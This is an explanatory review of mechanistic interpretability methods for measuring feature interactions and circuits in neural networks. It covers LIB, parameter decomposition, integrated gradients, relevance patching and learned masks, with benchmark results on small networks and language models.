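Bushnaq and colleagues expected a description without this slack to have fewer interactions and be easier to interpret. The basis they proposed removes the slack in activations and gradients, but not the kind that comes from synchronised neurons. To derive it, they assumed that activations and gradients are independent of each other and that each layer is largely separate from the rest, and they acknowledged that these were strong assumptions. They proved that in a purely linear network each feature in the new basis interacts with at most one feature in the next layer, but they had no such proof for networks with nonlinear layers.

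LIB finds the basis in two steps, working backwards from the last layer. The first uses principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. Bushnaq and colleagues subtracted the mean activation, dropped directions with almost no variation and rescaled the others to have equal variance. In the second step, they calculated the Jacobian for each input, a table of how fast each of the next layer's features changes as the activation moves along each remaining direction. The singular vectors of all these tables combined give directions ranked by how strongly the next layer responds to them. LIB uses these directions as its features, scales them by the strength of the response and drops those that have no effect.

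To test whether the features interact sparsely, Bushnaq and colleagues removed edges from the graph. To cut the edge from source j to target i, they set source j to zero, ran the next layer and used the new value for target i only. The other targets kept their normal values, and the rest of the network ran as usual. They cut the weakest edges first and searched for the fewest edges they could keep while preserving the network's performance.

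They ran this test with LIB and with plain principal components, using integrated gradients to measure the edges in both. The results compare two bases, so they can't show whether integrated gradients rank edges better than another attribution method would. In ReLU layers, a comparison with gradient times activation would have shown no difference, because the two methods give the same attributions. The tests give some indirect evidence about the attributions. If important edges had low attributions, the procedure would cut them early and have to stop with many edges left. Ending with few edges therefore suggests that both the basis and the ranking are reasonable, but ending with many could result from a problem with either.

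### Results on small networks

The first networks tested were five small transformers, trained from different random starting points to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Earlier research had shown that such networks usually solve the task by representing numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so Bushnaq and colleagues knew what to look for. In the attention layer, LIB kept accuracy above 99.9% with fewer edges than principal components did in all five networks, but in the MLP layer it did so in only three. LIB was better at leaving out directions that vary without affecting anything later in the network. Among the leading features of the middle layer across all five networks, the researchers counted 3 that seemed irrelevant with LIB and 14 with principal components. LIB's features weren't consistently better at isolating single frequencies.

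Bushnaq and colleagues measured interaction strengths in order to find modules, and the search gave mixed results. In one of the five networks, the clusters mostly separated the different frequencies. But the researchers had picked this network as the simplest and adjusted a setting of the clustering algorithm for it. The modules in the other four were less clear, and the researchers concluded that the algorithm didn't work reliably.

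LIB did better on five simple image classifiers, each with two hidden layers of 60 ReLU neurons. These networks sorted small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes and got 47% to 48% right. LIB needed fewer edges than principal components did in every layer of all five. In the network the paper examines most closely, about 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. The two hidden layers can have up to 3,600 edges between them.

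Bushnaq and colleagues also noticed a path of unusually strong edges running through all the layers of this network's graph, and found that the features on it distinguish animals from vehicles. The last feature on the path did this almost as well as the whole network, scoring 0.932 to the network's 0.946 on a standard scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they set the feature to its average value for the correct category, the network's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This intervention gives the network part of the right answer, so the gain shows that the network uses the feature to distinguish animals from vehicles. It doesn't show that the feature does only this, and the category explained only 54% of the feature's variation.

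### Results on language models

Bushnaq and colleagues then applied LIB to GPT2-small, a language model with 12 layers. They could remove 80% to 95% of the edges in its attention and MLP layers while raising the loss by less than 0.1, which they described as a relatively large increase. Two layers of 768 features have about 590,000 possible edges between them, so even removing 95% leaves about 29,000. They could remove slightly more edges with LIB than with principal components, but the difference was noisy.

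The researchers could make little sense of the remaining graph. The four leading features in a typical layer tracked a word's position in the text, and the graph correctly showed that position has a strong effect on attention. Most of the other features they examined had no clear meaning, and they found no modules. On TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model trained on children's stories, LIB was sparser than principal components in every attention and MLP layer, but Bushnaq and colleagues thought that even a similar improvement on GPT2-small wouldn't have been enough for their purposes. In their LessWrong summary, they called the project "mostly a negative result".

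A commenter there wondered whether saturation was the cause. Attention layers use a function called softmax to turn scores into weights that add up to 1. When one score is far above the rest, small changes in the scores barely affect the weights, so the gradient is close to zero even if the connection matters. One of the authors doubted this because evaluating the gradients along the whole path from a baseline had given qualitatively similar results. This informal evidence suggests that averaging gradients along a path made little difference in practice.

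The author's best guess was that the assumption behind LIB is wrong for language models. A basis can't have more directions than the layer has dimensions. If a language model represents many more features than that, with only a few active at a time, no basis can give each feature its own direction, however well we measure the interactions.

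## How have the authors and others measured such influence since 2024?

After LIB's negative result on language models, several of its authors switched from looking for a better basis for activations to decomposing the network's weights. This avoids the limit on the number of directions, because we can write a weight matrix as a sum of more pieces than it has rows or columns. They first used plain gradients to decide which pieces matter on a given input, then replaced these attributions with a trained predictor. They went back to gradient times activation to measure how strongly one piece influences another. Other researchers kept using integrated gradients and compared them with several other methods, mostly by how well each finds the parts that drive a model's final output.

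### From attributions to trained predictions

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). It treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and looks for component vectors that add up to it. Each component should be simple, and a few should be enough to reproduce the network's output on any one input. To choose those few, Braun and colleagues used the gradient of the output with respect to the weights to estimate each component's contribution. They then ran the network with only the highest-ranked components and trained these to match the original output. The estimate took one forward pass, plus one backward pass for each number in the output, whereas exact ablation would have required a forward pass for every combination of components.

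A wrong attribution can do more damage here than in an interaction graph, because it also determines which components the next training step improves. Braun and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with small errors, but often only after extensive tuning. They thought the attributions might be one reason the method needed so much tuning. They described gradient attributions as only a first-order approximation to ablation, unreliable when gradients become very small, as when a softmax saturates. They suggested using integrated gradients instead, or learning a mask for each input, which is a set of numbers specifying how much of each component to keep.

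In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) chose the learned mask. They argued that attribution methods in general, including gradients, often approximate causal importance poorly and sometimes fail basic sanity checks. They based this argument on earlier research, not on a new comparison with integrated gradients.

Their method splits each table of weights into subcomponents, each of which reads the incoming activation along one direction and writes its result along another. For each subcomponent, a small trained network predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by

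m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays intact. If g is 0, it may lose any fraction of its strength. Training pushes g towards 0 but also requires the output to stay the same under the random masks. The predictor therefore learns to give low values only to subcomponents that the network can lose in almost any combination.

The saturated example shows how this differs from ablating one source at a time. If we mask the two sources in min(z₁ + z₂, 1) when both equal 1, their sum becomes m₁ + m₂. To keep that sum from ever falling below 1, g₁ and g₂ must add up to at least 1, so the rule can't treat both sources as unimportant. Single ablations do, because the output stays at 1 when either source is removed alone.

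Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy networks and in two harder ones where APD had struggled. But they also made the pieces smaller and stopped fixing the number of active components in advance, so the improvement may not be due only to dropping attributions.

### Interaction strengths in a language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a third version of the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The main change was in training, which still used random ablations but now also searched for the ablations that most damaged the output.

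They then had to measure interaction strengths again, as in 2024. A subcomponent's activation, a, is how far the incoming activation extends along its reading direction, so it is the value of a feature. On one input, the attribution from source c′ to target c is

attr(c′ → c) = (∂a_c/∂a_c′)* × a_c′ × g_c′.

The first two factors are gradient times activation. The third is the source's causal importance, which removes sources the network doesn't need on that input. The asterisk means that the gradient cannot pass through any other subcomponent between the source and target.

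LIB compared only adjacent layers, so it didn't need this last rule. In a transformer, a subcomponent can affect a much later one both directly and through those in between. Suppose b = 4a and c = 2a + 3b, with a = 1, so c = 14. The ordinary gradient of c with respect to a is 14, of which 12 comes through b. Since b also gets a credit of 12, the graph would count that influence twice. With the indirect route blocked, a gets 2 and b gets 12.

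Bushnaq and colleagues warned that these numbers are only local measures of strength, which depend on the particular input and can be too low when a softmax saturates. The problem doesn't affect all links equally. The researchers say that the inputs to an attention layer's queries, keys and values, and to an MLP layer's neurons, are almost entirely linear combinations of earlier subcomponent activations, so the results of gradient-based methods can differ less there than on links that pass through the neurons or attention heads themselves.

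To summarise a link over a whole dataset, Bushnaq and colleagues summed its signed attributions, then divided by the source's total causal importance and by the root mean square of the target's activation. Because signed attributions can cancel, they also calculated a variant that uses the absolute value of the target's activation, which in effect flips the sign of an attribution whenever the target is negative. If a source contributes +3 when the target is positive and −3 when it is negative, the variant gives 6 instead of 0. But if the target is positive both times, the variant still gives 0. The root mean square used in the LIB project would give 3 in either case, so it is less likely to miss a strong link.

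### The princess who lost her crown

Bushnaq and colleagues drew graphs of these attributions for a few short texts. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". To find the subcomponents behind this prediction, they searched for the smallest set that kept the probability of "her" high. One search removed everything outside the set and ended with six subcomponents. Another, which also allowed for random and adversarial ablation, ended with 150.

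They tested each set in three ways. An adversarial test leaves some of the subcomponents outside the set partly in place, in whatever amounts hurt the prediction most, and removes no more than the simple test does.

| Set | Everything outside removed | Random partial removal | Adversarial partial removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

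The six subcomponents form two routes. One carries the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", through attention in the last layer. The other detects the verb and raises the probability of a pronoun. The six are almost exactly the most strongly attributed subcomponents on the two main routes of the larger graph, so strong attributions did identify parts of the model's actual computation. When the researchers ablated the subcomponent with the largest attribution to "her", the full model's top prediction changed to "his".

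But the six are far from a full account of how the model makes the prediction. They gave "her" a higher probability than the whole model does, which suggests that something is missing. Bushnaq and colleagues explained that the small set fails to suppress other routes to different words. A graph that shows only the strongest attributions can leave out the many weaker influences that suppress those routes. Even the larger set is incomplete, since its probability fell from 0.586 to 0.443 under the adversarial test.

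This also weakens the evidence from LIB's edge counts. The researchers didn't look for harmful combinations of partial cuts, so the counts may understate how many edges the networks use.

Even a complete set of edges would not explain the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish an attribution graph, which records how strongly one node influenced another, from a computational graph, which gives the function that turns earlier values into later ones. Only a computational graph would let us calculate the model's output without going back to the model. Apollo Research accepted this limit of attribution graphs in 2024, but Bushnaq and colleagues now treat it as a problem to solve. They have begun to measure how often two subcomponents drive the same neurons on the same input, because complicated interactions could arise there.

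### Integrated gradients on a common benchmark

Elsewhere, integrated gradients became a standard tool for finding circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a particular task. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues had applied them to features from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions out of a very large set. They measured how features affected the model's output, not the value of a later feature.

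That difference matters when reading later comparisons. If a source strongly drives a target feature that no later layer uses, the link is strong by the post's definition. But it has no effect on the output, so a good circuit-finding method should leave it out.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for such methods, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). They used four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks were arithmetic, two kinds of multiple-choice question, and adding the right name to the end of sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The circuits link whole attention heads and MLP layers, which are much coarser units than features.

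Each method scores the links by importance. Mueller and colleagues then kept a fraction of the links and replaced the activations on the rest with those from a contrasting input, such as the same sentence with other names. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer remained, where 1 means all of it. They repeated this for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the links to all of them. The main columns below show the average distance from 1, so lower is better. The last column uses a model trained to contain a known circuit and shows the chance that a method ranks a link in that circuit above one outside it, so higher is better.

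| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Easy science, Llama | Hard science, Llama | Mean of 11 model-task pairs | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Ablating each link separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – | 0.28 |
| Gradient at one point | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, moving the input | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
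| Integrated gradients, moving hidden activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

Mueller and colleagues concluded that the version of integrated gradients that moves the input performed best on average. Its lead over a single gradient is small and comes mostly from one case, Qwen-2.5 on the names task. Another version, which moves hidden activations and is the closest to the post's, had the best score on the known circuit and did well on most tasks, but it was clearly worse than a single gradient on science questions with Llama. Both versions sampled only five points along the path.

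The scores for ablation are more surprising, because ablation measures the effect of each link exactly. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for it because it was so slow. They also pointed out that the effects of ablating links separately may not predict the effect of ablating many at once. Redundancy can cause this, as in the saturated example. Ablating links one at a time is therefore a doubtful standard for judging attributions if the aim is to find a whole circuit.

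### Relevance patching

Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, kept the speed of a single gradient but changed how the gradient passes through the network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the score of a component as

(a(x) − a(x′)) × ∂L_rep(x′)/∂a,

where a(x) and a(x′) are its activations on the original and contrasting inputs. L_rep is the output measure, calculated through a replacement model that produces the same outputs as the real one but has different gradients.

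*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* describes the replacement rules for Llama. The activation function SiLU multiplies a number x by a fraction that depends on x, and relevance patching treats this fraction as a constant. The slope it uses is then the output divided by x, which equals the average slope between 0 and x. Where the network multiplies two variables, the method halves the gradient, so each variable gets half the credit for the product. For either operation alone, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would give the same result, but relevance patching gets it without sampling a path.

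The two methods differ more in attention layers. Relevance patching treats the attention weights as constants, so it leaves out a source's effect on which tokens the model attends to, which is a drawback for measuring interactions between features. Bushnaq and colleagues' graphs include links from the keys that help to set those weights.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compares relevance patching with integrated gradients on Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences in which the verb must agree with a singular or plural subject. The researchers scored components on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-ranked, set the rest to their average values and tested the result on 40 new pairs. Relevance patching found better circuits in almost all settings, with one backward pass instead of ten. It brought no improvement for sparse autoencoder features in the residual stream, the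 running total to which every layer adds its output. About 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly. Relevance patching was also the best attribution method the researchers tested on the MIB benchmark. They later used it for links between individual neurons, but these comparisons rank components by their effect on the output.

### Learned masks

By September 2026, the learned mask from *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) led MIB's public leaderboard. The researchers gave every component a trainable score. At each training step, they randomly chose how many components to keep, used the scores to decide how far to replace each one with its value on the contrasting input, and adjusted the scores to preserve the model's answer. The method averaged 5.6 on MIB's other measure, which rewards circuits for strengthening the right answer,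 while the runner-up averaged 1.95. A circuit that matched the model at every size would get about 1, so both methods' circuits exaggerate the model's preference.

Arora and colleagues therefore added a measure of how often small circuits still favor the right answer. Integrated gradients were much more competitive on this measure, with the learned mask either ahead or slightly behind, depending on the type of component. Sampling small circuits more often in training put the learned mask ahead but somewhat worsened its other score.

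They also proved that the learned mask starts out as a form of integrated gradients. After one step of simple gradient descent, the average score of a component is, up to a constant factor and a small error,

∫₀¹ 6t(1 − t) E(t) dt, minus the mean of this quantity over all components.

E(t) is the component's gradient times its change in activation, measured when every component is a blend in which its actual computation has share t. Ordinary integrated gradients weight all values of t equally. Here the weight is 1.5 in the middle and zero at both ends, which partly answers a reader's objection to the post's use of the derivative at the baseline. In later steps, the components have different scores and the method replaces them by different amounts. A component's score then depends on which others are present, which a single straight path can't capture.

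Learned masks can produce misleadingly small circuits, as the princess example shows. Bushnaq and colleagues expect this in general when masks are trained without an adversary, and Arora and colleagues' training varies the masks at random but has no adversary. MIB wouldn't reveal the problem, because it replaces everything outside a circuit at once, much like the test that the six subcomponents passed.
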